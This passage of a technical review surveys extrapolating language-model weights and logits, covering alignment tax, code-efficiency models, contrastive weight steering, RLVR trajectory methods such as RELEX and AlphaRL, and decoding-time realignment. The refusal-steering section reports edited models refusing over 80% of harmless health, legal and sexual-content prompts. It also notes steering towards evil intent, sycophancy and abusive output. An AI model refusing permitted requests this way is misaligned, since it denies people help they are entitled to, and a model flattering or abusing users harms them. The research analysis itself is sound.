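| Double the learning rate | 5.20 | 374 | 0.5 | 5.54 | 495 |
| Four times the learning rate | 5.33 | 365 | 0.4 | 5.52 | 434 |
| AdaGrad optimizer | 3.42 | 246 | 15.0 | 6.25 | 603 |
| RMSprop optimizer | 4.88 | 344 | 0.4 | 5.08 | 381 |

Every setting that gave a better model before extrapolation gave a worse one afterwards. AdaGrad, whose steps shrink as training goes on, is the extreme case. Training with it raised the reward by only 0.45 over the SFT checkpoint's 2.97, yet extrapolating its weight difference to 16 times the trained size gave the highest reward in the table. The total gain was about seven times the gain from training, so the reward grew much less than proportionally, but it kept rising far past the trained size.

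Zheng and colleagues again blame length bias, since the models trained with more epochs or higher learning rates wrote longer answers than the default model. The answer lengths after extrapolation don't fit this explanation well. The extrapolated default model wrote 567 tokens per answer, while the extrapolated two-epoch model wrote 362 and scored a point lower. If the second epoch had mainly taught the model to write longer answers, extrapolation should have made its answers longer than the default model's.

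Overfitting to particular training pairs could explain the result without any change in length. Zheng and colleagues suggest another explanation for the three-epoch run, that its weights may have moved too far for the first-order approximation to hold. Separating these explanations would require comparing weight differences of equal size produced by different data. Whichever is right, extrapolating from a lightly trained checkpoint worked better in these runs than extrapolating from a well-trained one.

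### Alignment tax

Reward and win rate measure what preference training is meant to improve. The alignment tax is the performance a model loses on other tasks because of that training. Zheng and colleagues measured it by running their models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

DPO raised Zephyr's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and lowered its score on GSM8K. Extrapolation pushed both scores further in the same directions. The effect was usually smaller for the twelve released models, where the best α was at most 0.5. This suggests that saving compute by training less tends to worsen the side effects, because a partly trained model needs a larger α to catch up, and a larger α tends to exaggerate them more.

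Some of the measured loss may come from the benchmarks' prompt format. It differed from the chat format of AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and Zheng and colleagues note that this mismatch could lower the scores of chat-tuned models.

Alignment and extrapolation don't always reduce mathematical ability. In Shiromani's tests, Tülu 3's GSM8K score rose with both DPO and extrapolation. Which skills a model loses depends on what its preference data rewarded and left out. Developers can compare the starting and aligned checkpoints on a wide set of tasks before extrapolating, because a skill that declined between them will probably decline further.

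### Loose and strict tests for code

*Correctness vs Efficiency* describes an attempt to build a difference that contains only one thing. It starts from a common fault in reinforcement learning for programming. If the tests that decide the reward use only small inputs, a slow brute-force program can pass them, and the model learns to write slow programs.

The researchers trained several models from one SFT checkpoint on the same problems and changed only the strictness of the tests. The loosest reward required a program to pass every test with an input shorter than 100 characters. Stricter rewards raised the limit to 1,000, 10,000 and so on, and the strictest required it to pass every test. They repeated this for models that reason and then write code, models that can run Python while they work, and models with access to a terminal. The largest model had 32 billion parameters.

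They then ran all the models on the full tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Each program either solved the problem, ran out of time or memory, gave a wrong answer or crashed, or came in a form the grader could not read. On hard problems, models trained on stricter tests ran out of time less often but gave more wrong answers, and the share of solved problems hardly changed. Near the limit of a model's ability, a fast algorithm is presumably harder to get right than a slow one.

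A program that times out could also be wrong. To separate slow programs from wrong ones, the researchers reran the timed-out programs with 100 times the usual time limit, and between 16% and 40% passed every test. A language model judged those that still timed out, and humans reviewed the disputed cases. In total, 5% to 32% of the original timeouts were wrong programs, but the trade-off between slow and wrong programs remained.

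#### Extrapolating past the strict model

The line here joins two models trained from the same SFT checkpoint, with the loose one at λ = 0 and the strict one at λ = 1. Blended models between the two reproduced the results of the runs with intermediate tests. Past the strict model, timeouts kept falling and wrong answers kept rising, and past the loose model the opposite happened.

For the 32B model with Python, the share of solved problems stayed nearly flat from λ = −0.5 to λ = 1.5. It dropped outside that range, mostly because the model ran out of tokens before finishing an answer. The models with a terminal extrapolated most cleanly, while those that only reasoned were noisier and degraded earlier. The stable range was narrower for a 7B model, especially on the loose side, where unreadable output dominated below λ = −1.

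Extrapolation made correct programs faster. On the 141 medium and hard problems that both the strict model and the λ = 2 model solved, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). Where the strict model's program took more than a second, the extrapolated model's program ran 1.30 times as fast on average and was faster on 71% of problems. A language model compared pairs of programs with a clear speed-up and attributed about half of the improvements to a better algorithm or data structure.

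This speed test used λ = 2, which is outside the range where the solve rate was flat. It also leaves out the problems that the strict model solved and the extrapolated one did not. The result therefore applies only to the programs that still work, and a developer who wants to solve the most problems would have to weigh it against the problems the extrapolated model no longer solves.

The set of solved problems also changes considerably with λ, even though the solve rate stays flat. With ten attempts per hard problem at each value of λ, 24.4% of problems were solved at every value, 28.5% at none, and 47.2% at only some. Models at neighbouring values shared more than 80% of their solved problems, but those at the lowest and highest values shared only about 55%. Some of this change is luck, since a model that solves a problem once in ten attempts may easily miss it in another ten, but luck alone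 would not make the overlap fall steadily as the values of λ get further apart.

The researchers used the turnover by splitting a budget of 250 attempts per problem among five models along the line. This raised the share of problems with at least one correct program by 3.3% over the best single model. That gain is a best case, because they had picked the five models on the same problems. A selection carried over to newer problems helped only with larger budgets.

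### Subtracting models with opposite behaviours

The loose and strict models share everything that training on competitive programming taught them, and subtraction removes it. Contrastive weight steering, which Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger proposed in 2025, applies the same idea to behaviour in conversation. A developer fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. If both copies also learn something in common, such as the style of the training data, call that part s and the behaviour t:

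θ⁺ = θ₀ + s + t

θ⁻ = θ₀ + s − t

θ⁺ − θ⁻ = 2t

The developer adds α times this difference to the original model. In this idealized case, α = 0.5 gives the behaviour at the strength training produced, and α = 1 doubles it. Real pairs are rarely this symmetrical. For example, if the original model already behaves like θ⁻, training it to do so will hardly change its weights.

The shared part can be large. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) fine-tuned ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each on dialogues by speakers with a high or low level of one of five personality traits, such as extraversion, and subtracted the original model's weights from each copy's. All ten differences pointed partly in the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.3. Unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions would have a similarity near zero.

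Adding one difference, multiplied by α, worked as intended. Scores on a personality questionnaire rose or fell steadily with α, and between α = 1 and α = 2 the trait became more extreme than training had made it. The low-agreeableness model was self-centred at α = 1 and openly abusive at α = 2.

Subtracting a difference worked less well. Removing the low-openness difference should have made the model more open, but its openness score fell from 4.24 to 3.44 on a five-point scale. For all five traits, the score fell whether Sun and colleagues subtracted the high version or the low one. The models began answering questions about themselves with disclaimers that an AI has no feelings. Sun and colleagues think each difference contains general conversational ability along with its trait, so subtracting it removes both. Subtracting the low version from the high one should cancel much of that shared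 ability.

#### Side effects on arithmetic

A difference can still have side effects after the shared part cancels. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) compares contrastive differences with ordinary, one-sided task vectors on three behaviours: evil intent, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A difference should strengthen the behaviour when added and suppress it when subtracted.

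The contrastive differences suppressed the target behavior better than the one-sided ones in all six comparisons. When prompts urged the unedited Llama 3.1 8B to hallucinate, a judge scored its hallucination at 97.5 out of 100. Subtracting the one-sided difference lowered the score to 26.0, and subtracting the contrastive difference lowered it to 3.3. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, mostly stayed within a point of the original, but subtracting Llama's contrastive hallucination difference lowered them by four or five points. Some edited models failed badly on GSM8K, as this table of the percentage of correct answers shows.

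| Model and behaviour | Original | One-sided, added | One-sided, subtracted | Contrastive, added | Contrastive, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 77.1 | 60.0 | 75.9 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Llama, hallucination | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 36.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.7 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 78.5 | 74.3 | 79.7 | 76.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 78.5 | 79.5 | 76.7 | 63.8 | 74.6 |
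| Qwen, sycophancy | 78.5 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 63.8 | 80.4 |

Perin and colleagues subtracted two or three contrastive differences from Llama at once. Its GSM8K score stayed at 76.9% when they subtracted the evil and sycophancy differences together, but fell below 2% for every combination that included hallucination. The model could still answer most of its usual MMLU questions, so it had probably not lost the ability to add. It may have stopped writing out solutions, or stopped giving answers in a form the grader accepts.

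The choice of multiple may have caused part of this damage. For each method, Perin and colleagues chose the setting that most strengthened the behaviour while a judge still rated the text as coherent. To suppress the behaviour, they reversed the sign without searching again. A smaller multiple might have suppressed hallucination enough without harming arithmetic. Perin and colleagues also used the contrastive models as baselines for their own method, which builds weight changes from a model's internal activations without fine-tuning and caused much less damage in these tests.

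#### Refusing harmless requests

In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used contrastive differences to make models refuse more harmful requests. For each of five categories, they fine-tuned one copy of the model to refuse a set of harmful prompts and another to comply with the same prompts. They tested the result on 500 new harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts that Gemma 3 4B refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts it refused. The unedited model refused 0.4% of the harmless prompts.

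| Category | Refusal-tuned copy alone | Contrastive, α = 1 | Contrastive, α = 1.5 | Contrastive, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 57.0 / 99.8 | 2.2 / 83.6 | 7.8 / 96.0 | 42.0 / 99.2 |
| Hate speech | 18.6 / 99.6 | 1.0 / 86.4 | 1.4 / 92.4 | 4.2 / 96.8 |
| Health advice | 83.4 / 99.4 | 4.2 / 47.2 | 40.2 / 89.0 | 89.2 / 99.0 |
| Legal advice | 90.8 / 99.2 | 3.2 / 23.8 | 34.4 / 81.8 | 86.4 / 96.6 |
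| Sexual content | 68.6 / 99.6 | 3.6 / 83.0 | 32.2 / 99.0 | 82.0 / 100.0 |

At α = 1, the contrastive models look far more selective than the refusal-tuned copies, but they also refuse fewer harmful prompts. By α = 2, they refuse nearly all harmful prompts, but also more than 80% of harmless ones for health, legal and sexual content, which makes them about as indiscriminate as the refusal-tuned copies. Subtracting the opposite model usefully let the developers adjust the strength of refusal, but it did little to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

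This may be because both copies were trained only on harmful prompts, one to refuse and the other to comply, so neither had to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The difference between them is therefore a direction for refusing in general. At low multiples, the original model's ability to recognize harmful requests probably still determines most responses, but at high multiples the push to refuse overrides it.

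Refusal also spread between categories. When Kasliwal and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B with a difference trained only on crime, the model's refusal rate rose from 50% to 90% on a separate set of unsafe health questions, and from 65% to 100% on a group of questions that included legal advice.

The proposed remedy is to fine-tune only the output channels in the feed-forward layers that most affect the choice between refusing and complying. The method ranks channels by their estimated effect and trains the top 15–20%, which contain under 5% of all the network's weights. On crime prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 15.4% of harmless requests and 86.0% of harmful ones when all the feed-forward output weights were trained. Training only the selected channels cut refusals of harmless requests to 2.6% and lowered refusals of harmful ones only slightly, to 83.6%.

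The benefit is less clear elsewhere. For sexual content on the same model, the restriction nearly doubled refusals of harmless prompts, from 3.8% to 7.2%, with no real gain on harmful ones. On Gemma 3 4B, Kasliwal and colleagues compared their method with an unrestricted difference at α = 1.5, where it does badly. With the unrestricted difference at α = 1, the model refused 83.0% of sexual prompts and 3.6% of harmless ones, compared with 74.2% and 3.2% with the restricted one. Each result also comes from a single training run.

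### What makes a difference clean

*Correctness vs Efficiency* gives conditions for interpreting the difference between two models' weights. The models should start from the same checkpoint, differ in one interpretable factor, and share everything else about their training. Otherwise the difference mixes several changes, and nobody can tell which one caused the behaviour past the endpoints.

A start checkpoint and its preference-tuned successor automatically meet the first condition but fail the second, because only one of them had preference training. Two runs from the same start come closer to meeting both. The length-biased and random-data models in the ExPO experiment nearly do, since they differ only in which preference pairs they saw and in what order. Subtracting one from the other would give a rough direction for length, which a developer could try to remove from an extrapolated model.

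The two copies must also differ in the behaviour the developers want to change. In the refusal experiments, the copies differed only in whether they refused, but the developers wanted to change which requests they refused. If both copies had been trained to answer harmless prompts normally, they would have shared that behaviour, and amplifying the difference between them would have been less likely to disturb it.

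*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* shows how a rule can be shared in this way. Its two models generate traffic for testing self-driving cars, one favouring dangerous manoeuvres and the other realistic ones. Both learned from pairs in which any path that obeyed the road map beat any path that did not. Their training differed only in the weights given to danger, R, and to a penalty for unrealistic driving, P. The first model's reward was w*R − (1 − w*)P, with w* above one half, and the second's was (1 − w*)R − w*P. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

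(2w* − 1)(R + P)

The map rule is in neither reward, so it doesn't appear in this expression. P appears with a positive sign, so a step towards more danger also makes the driving less realistic. Changing one factor in training can change more than one behaviour, as it also did in the code models, where a single change in the tests affected both speed and correctness.

Smooth blending between two models also doesn't guarantee useful extrapolation beyond them. In a smaller experiment, the code researchers blended a model that was better at solving problems on the first attempt with one that was better when it had many attempts. Changing the proportions traded one strength smoothly for the other, but extrapolating past either model added only modest gains.

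## Extrapolating along a reinforcement learning run

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is slow, because the model has to write many complete answers before each update. If the weights move in a nearly straight line during a run, a developer could stop early and calculate where they were heading. Both points on the line then come from the same run. With checkpoints, or anchors, at steps t₀ and t₁, the multiple for a later step t is

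λ = (t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

Most of these experiments use GRPO, an RLVR algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

### How straight the path is

Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the value of each weight that changed during training, plotted against the training step, and recorded R², the share of the weight's variation that the line explains. For the outputs, they used the start checkpoint to generate 64 solutions to each problem in AIME24, the 2024 edition of a hard American mathematics competition. They then computed the log-probability of each token in those solutions under every later checkpoint.

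They did this for 12 RL runs with different models, data, algorithms and settings, and for one SFT run. The table shows a selection.

| Run | Median R², weights | Weights above 0.7 | Median R², tokens | Tokens above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1.5B model | 0.845 | 79% | 0.831 | 72% |
| Same, ten times the learning rate | 0.835 | 76% | 0.783 | 66% |
| Same, plain gradient descent instead of AdamW | 0.810 | 73% | 0.768 | 63% |
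| REINFORCE++ (another RL algorithm), 1.5B | 0.732 | 71% | 0.758 | 62% |
| GRPO, Qwen3 8B, no SFT beforehand | 0.868 | 82% | 0.829 | 71% |
| GRPO, 32B, instruction following | 0.811 | 78% | 0.826 | 71% |
| SFT, 1.5B | 0.426 | 26% | 0.344 | 21% |

R² can mislead here because random drift often looks like a trend. A random walk, in which each step is as likely to go up as down, averages an R² of about 0.44 against time. A straight line therefore fits the SFT weights about as well as it fits a random walk, and 0.7 is a weaker threshold than it seems. The RL weights still exceed it by enough to suggest real, steady movement. The SFT run is also a poor control, since it used a different model, easier problems and a learning rate 1,000 times the usual RL setting.

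The tokens whose log-probabilities changed most also tended to change most steadily. Many were words that direct an argument, such as "wait" and "but", which became steadily more likely, and "alternatively", which became less likely. Tokens inside calculations hardly changed.

### Why it might be straight

The results in the table are evidence against some simple explanations, since the path stayed straight with a higher learning rate, without the AdamW optimizer's momentum, and without SFT beforehand. Wang and colleagues attribute the straightness to noise in the reward. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, so a correct step is punished if a later slip spoils the answer, and a bad step is rewarded if the model recovers. Over many answers these errors should mostly cancel, leaving a push towards patterns that occur often in correct answers. This push points the same way from one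 training step to the next.

They also prove that, for a simplified version of GRPO, the gradient near the start checkpoint is close to

√(p / (1 − p)) × v

where p is the share of answers that are correct and v is the average gradient of correct answers at the start. The direction v is fixed, so the weights keep heading the same way. Their speed can still vary, since the square root rises from 0.5 to 2 as p goes from 20% to 80%.

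The proof assumes "lazy training", in which the gradient of each answer's log-probability barely changes as the weights move, and doesn't depend on noisy rewards. The error bound grows with distance from the start checkpoint and with how much the gradients differ between correct answers. The theorem therefore supports a straight path near the start checkpoint, but not the claim that noise makes the path straight.

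A separate experiment tests that claim by adding noise to SFT. Flipping the sign of the loss on randomly chosen tokens raised the median R² of the weights from 0.426 to 0.582. Flipping it for whole answers, each cut off at a random point, raised it to 0.568. Adding more noise lowered R² again. Noise can evidently make a path more linear, but neither version came near the 0.732 of the least linear RL run, so something else probably contributes to the linearity of RL.

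Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, provide separate evidence for the lazy-training assumption. They tested whether a model's outputs respond linearly to its weights. Logits follow a straight line through training only if this holds and the weights also move linearly over time. For each of six public models, they took the start checkpoint's logits, added the first-order effect of the full weight change, and compared the resulting probabilities with the trained model's. The KL divergence was between 0.04 and 0.125 for the four RL models, but 12.7 and 17.9 for the two SFT models.

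The approximation began to fail when Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3B model only on problems that were hard for it and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps. Over that period, the model lost the ability to solve some easy problems but solved more of the problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts. Extrapolation may therefore be least reliable when RL is teaching a model something new.

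### Projecting from two checkpoints

The simplest method extends the usual line through the two anchors. Wang and colleagues tried it on weights from a public run called DeepScaleR. With anchors at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME24 rose until the target step reached about 900, where λ is 3, and then fell. They argue that it fell because 300 steps give only a rough estimate of each weight's slope, and a larger λ magnifies the error along with the progress.

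They recommend placing the first anchor 20–30% of the way through the training budget, to skip the unsteady early phase, and the second at the last available step. The choice of first anchor made little difference in their tests. The best λ depended on the task, so a developer has to find it with a validation set.

They also extrapolated logits, and the table compares the result with ordinary RL. The mathematics scores are averaged over 64 attempts per problem, and the code scores over four.

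| Benchmark | Ordinary RL | Extrapolated logits |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 41.9% | 44.6% |
| AIME25 | 31.4% | 33.3% |
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 89.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.9% | 19.8% |

The average gain is about 2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that late RL training damages the model, for example by making its answers too uniform, and that extrapolating from earlier checkpoints avoids this. If so, extrapolation could produce a better model than the run it was meant to predict. But the code baseline looks weak. In their other experiments, ordinary RL on the same run scored 27–29% on LiveCodeBench at every budget from 200 to 1,200 steps, well above both figures in the table. Either the evaluation settings differed, or the baseline had already lost much of its coding ability.

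### Alternating training with projection

Errors grow with distance, so the next method takes shorter leaps and checks the direction between them. Periodic re-grounding repeats a cycle of m ordinary RL steps followed by n projected ones. If a cycle starts at step τ, each projected step adds the average change over the m real steps:

W(k + 1) = W(k) + [W(τ + m) − W(τ)] / m

The projected steps need no answers, grading or gradients. The next block of real training starts from the projected weights and gives a new direction.

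With 20 real steps and 100 projected steps per cycle, the model exceeded 38% on AIME24 after 180 real steps. Ordinary RL needed 1,100 steps, 6.1 times as many. Including projected steps, the model had taken between 980 and 1,080, so at this stage a projected step improved the model about as much as a real one.

Each projected step replaced less ordinary training as accuracy rose. To reach 40% accuracy, Wang and colleagues used a more cautious cycle of 100 real and 100 projected steps. This took 900 real steps, while ordinary training took about 1.6 times as many. By then the model had also taken at least 800 projected steps, which replaced only about 540 steps of ordinary training.

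With the same number of real steps, re-grounding raised the average over the four benchmarks by 1.0 to 2.1 points. All three mathematics scores improved at every budget, though one MATH-500 gain was negligible. The code score rose at two budgets and fell at two.

When Wang and colleagues took longer steps by multiplying the learning rate by ten, accuracy on AIME24 fell from 42% to 32%. Individual gradients had a correlation below 0.03 with the run's main direction, so a higher learning rate mostly enlarges noise. Averaging over 20 steps before extrapolating removes some of that noise.

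### RELEX: one direction for each tensor

Two-point extrapolation ignores every checkpoint between the anchors. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* introduces RELEX, which uses all of them and discards most of the movement they contain. Its researchers trained three Qwen models for 500 steps on mathematics problems and saved the weights after every step. To predict the last checkpoint from the first 75, RELEX treats each tensor (such as one weight matrix in one layer) separately:

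1. Subtract the tensor's starting values from its values at each saved step.
2. Flatten each difference into one long row and stack the 75 rows into a table.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the top singular vector, the single direction that accounts for as much of the table as possible.
4. Measure how far the tensor had moved in that direction at each step. This number is the coefficient.
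5. Fit a straight line to the coefficients and read off its value at step 500.
6. Multiply the direction by that value and add the result to the starting weights.

Suppose a tensor has two weights, and after steps 1, 2 and 3 they have changed by (1.0, 2.1), (2.1, 3.9) and (2.9, 6.0) in total. The top direction is about (0.45, 0.90), and the coefficients along it are 2.33, 4.43 and 6.66. RELEX drops the small departures from this direction and fits a line to the coefficients. The line rises by 2.17 per step and reaches 21.8 at step 10, so the predicted total changes are 9.7 and 19.5.

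The decomposition and the line fit take little computation. Storing 75 full checkpoints is more of a burden, although an ordinary run doesn't need that many.

#### Comparison at the same training cost

The researchers compared RELEX with other methods that also used only the first 15% of the run, or 20% for the 8B model. The table gives accuracy on MATH, the benchmark that matches the training problems, followed by the average over MATH and five competition benchmarks. "Two-point" means the methods of Wang and colleagues.

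| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 48.2 / 19.1 | 64.0 / 26.2 | 73.9 / 30.8 |
| Full RL run | 71.5 / 28.4 | 85.5 / 42.3 | 88.5 / 47.1 |
| RELEX | 71.6 / 30.0 | 85.6 / 43.0 | 87.4 / 46.2 |
| Two-point weights | 70.4 / 28.3 | 82.8 / 40.3 | 87.2 / 43.7 |
| ExPO | 67.7 / 27.2 | 82.7 / 39.8 | 85.5 / 41.7 |
| AlphaRL | 67.3 / 26.3 | 80.7 / 36.6 | 85.0 / 41.5 |
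| Two-point logits | 64.9 / 25.0 | 79.2 / 36.7 | 81.8 / 40.7 |

RELEX matches the full run on the two smaller models and comes within about a point on the largest. Its lead over two-point weight extrapolation on MATH is small, except on the 4B model. The researchers tried windows of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps and, for each model, based the headline result on the window with the highest MATH score at step 500, which favors RELEX. With the other windows, the 1.5B model scored between 70.4 and 70.9, about the same as two-point extrapolation. The best window varied between models, so a developer would have to search for it.

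All six benchmarks test mathematics, so they don't show what happens to the model's other abilities. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that the leading component of an RLVR update preserves mathematical reasoning but not other knowledge.

#### Straight lines, curves and more directions

The researchers varied one part of RELEX at a time on the 1.5B model, always fitting to the first 75 steps. The table shows accuracy on MATH at later target steps.

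| Version | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELEX (one direction, straight line) | 67.8 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| Raw weights | 67.4 | 68.5 | 69.8 | 70.4 | 70.7 |
| Ten directions | 67.4 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Cubic polynomial | 66.9 | 17.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Neural network | 67.2 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 72.1 |

A cubic can fit the first 75 steps closely and then curve away, and by step 300 the model it predicted no longer worked. Adding directions slightly lowered accuracy. The neural network scored higher than the straight line at steps 300 and 500, with 72.1 against 71.6 at step 500, although the paper concludes that nonlinear prediction brings no further gain. The difference is small, and the network takes more work to fit and tune, so the line is still a sensible default.

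#### What the good fit means

The coefficients followed a straight line with an R² above 0.98 for most tensors. The researchers take this as evidence that RLVR follows a simple, predictable path and that keeping one direction removes noise. But the extrapolated weights were not close to the real ones. By step 500, the predicted change was 2.7 times as long as the true change, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.35.

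A random walk would produce almost the same numbers. If every update in a very large tensor were independent noise with no preferred direction, the top coefficient would still rise smoothly along the first quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of 0.96. Projecting from step 75 to step 500 would give a change about 2.5 times as long as the true change, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to it.

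The smooth coefficients are therefore weak evidence about whether the path is straight. The accuracy of the extrapolated models is much better evidence, since extrapolating pure noise should not improve a model. The most likely interpretation is that most of the movement in these runs was random and had little effect on accuracy, while the rest was a small useful drift. Extrapolation enlarges both, so RELEX can produce a model as good as the fully trained one without predicting its weights.

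### Conflicting results for logits

Wang and colleagues got their best results from extrapolating logits, whereas in the RELEX comparison this method came last on MATH for all three models. The two tests had different goals and conditions. Wang and colleagues wanted to improve on a long run, did not limit logit extrapolation to a fixed share of that run's compute, and compared the result with a baseline that they think late training had harmed. The RELEX researchers wanted to replace most of a run, and their baseline had levelled off without any reported collapse.

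The anchors also differed. The RELEX comparison extrapolated from the base model and step 75 to step 500, so λ was 6.7. For the 8B model, λ was 5. Wang and colleagues found that weight extrapolation from steps 0 and 300 performed best at a λ of about 3, and they advise tuning λ. They don't report the anchors or λ behind their logit scores, so an exact comparison is impossible.

Too large a multiple would help explain why logit extrapolation scored only 64.9 on the 1.5B model. RELEX reached 67.8 on the same model when it projected only to step 100. But two-point weight extrapolation scored 70.4 with the same anchors and target as logit extrapolation, so the multiple alone can't explain why logits did worse than weights. The starting model may matter too, because Wang and colleagues used one that could already reason at length, while the RELEX runs started from base models. Settling the question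 would require tuning λ separately for weights and logits, with the same early and late anchors for both.

### AlphaRL: predicting from accuracy

An earlier method, AlphaRL, fits its line to accuracy instead of training steps. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) first replaced each weight matrix's total change from training with its rank-1 approximation (a column of numbers multiplied by a row), rescaled to the size of the full change. The simplified models kept 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on average. The abstract calls this 99% of the gains, but the measure is a ratio of total accuracies, so it includes accuracy the base model already had.

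RELEX and AlphaRL use "rank-1" differently. RELEX reduces the table of changes over time to one direction, which can be any pattern of changes across a matrix, while AlphaRL restricts the pattern itself to rank 1.

AlphaRL predicts a finished model by fitting a linear relationship between the column from each early checkpoint and that checkpoint's accuracy on MATH-500. It then solves for the column that should match the fully trained model's accuracy and combines it with the row from the latest checkpoint. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks for Qwen3 8B with three RL algorithms.

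| Algorithm | 10% of training | With AlphaRL | 40% of training | With AlphaRL | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.6 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 39.4 | 43.4 | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 39.9 | 43.7 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

The advertised speed-up of 2.5 times comes from stopping at 40% of the run. AlphaRL also worked outside mathematics. For a 4B model learning a simple form of poker through self-play, it raised the win rate at 40% of training from 43% to 59%, compared with 65% after the full run. But Cai and colleagues express accuracy relative to that of the fully trained model, and a developer hoping to skip the rest of the run would not know that figure. They also fit to MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks they report.

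Cai and colleagues argue that the rank-1 pattern is distinctive of RL. On MATH-500, the simplified RL model kept all of its accuracy, a DPO model kept 62% and an SFT model kept 2.5%. The rescaling makes the SFT result hard to interpret. The leading component made up only 7.7% of the size of the SFT update, so restoring the full size meant multiplying it by about 13, compared with about 5 for RL. The SFT update was also roughly 1,000 times larger than the RL update before rescaling. The low score may only show that such a large change in one direction breaks a model.

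### Independent tests

*Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* challenges the assumption that updates follow a straight line during training. The researchers fitted lines to the rank-1 parts of the updates at ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the updates, R² was below zero, meaning that the line predicted the later values less accurately than their average would have.

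This doesn't necessarily contradict the 0.98 reported for RELEX, which measures how well a line fits the checkpoints used to fit it, while the figure here measures prediction. The predicted quantities also differ, because RELEX uses the same direction throughout, while each update here has its own rank-1 approximation, whose direction can change from one checkpoint to the next.

The same paper compared finished models after 250 real training steps. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks for the two smaller models and on five for the larger ones. NExt, the paper's own method, trains a small neural network to predict the updates.

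| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 250 steps | 18.9 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 26.3 |
| AlphaRL, 250 steps | 19.7 | 28.4 | 21.6 | 25.0 |
| RL-Extra, 250 steps | 18.7 | 29.6 | 22.7 | 26.2 |
| NExt, 250 steps | 21.6 | 31.0 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| GRPO, 400 steps | 21.1 | 30.7 | 24.0 | 27.7 |

RL-Extra extrapolates all the weights linearly. It is apparently the method of Wang and colleagues, though the paper seems to have swapped its citations for RL-Extra and AlphaRL. Each linear method beat ordinary training on only one of the four models. NExt slightly beat 400 steps of ordinary training on all four. Its 250 steps include 100 steps of further RL after the projection, which can correct some of the projection's errors, as re-grounding does.

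Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, tested six points on the line through two checkpoints from late in a 1.5B model's long run, at steps 2,600 and 3,600. Some points lay between the checkpoints and others beyond them. The best, an extrapolation to λ = 1.5, scored 49.2% on AIME24, below the later checkpoint's 50.8%. Combining the main part of the later checkpoint's update with the remainder of the earlier one's scored 54.2%.

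This is only weak evidence against extrapolation. Yang and colleagues sampled four answers to each of AIME24's 30 problems, and the extrapolated model got 59 of the 120 right, compared with 61 for the later checkpoint. The run had also gained just four correct answers between steps 2,600 and 3,600, so there was little improvement to extrapolate.

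## Extrapolating logits between two versions of one model

Extrapolating logits leaves both checkpoints unchanged and affects only the choice of the next token. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) linked the method to the KL penalty in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. Under ideal conditions, doubling the logit difference gives the model that training would have produced with half the penalty.

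### The procedure for one token

To write an answer, a program repeats these steps:

1. Run both checkpoints on the prompt and everything generated so far.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, subtract the start checkpoint's logit from the aligned checkpoint's.
3. Multiply the differences by λ and add them to the start checkpoint's logits.
4. Turn the results into probabilities with the softmax.
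5. Draw a token, append it to the text and return to step 1.

Each token takes two forward passes (runs of the text through a network) instead of one, and both models have to fit in memory. Generation therefore takes about twice as much compute for as long as the model is in use. But the developer doesn't have to make or store a new model file, and can change λ for each user or prompt.

Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest avoiding the extra computation at inference by using logits to find a good λ, then retraining once with the corresponding penalty. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) trained a single model to imitate the combined probabilities. Both approaches require more training, which extrapolation was meant to avoid.

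### Dividing the KL penalty by λ

For a penalty β and a reward r, the exact solution to KL-penalized training is

p_β(y | x) = p_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers. Changing the penalty to β/λ raises the exponential to the power λ:

p_β/λ(y | x) ∝ p_start(y | x) × [exp(r(x, y) / β)]^λ

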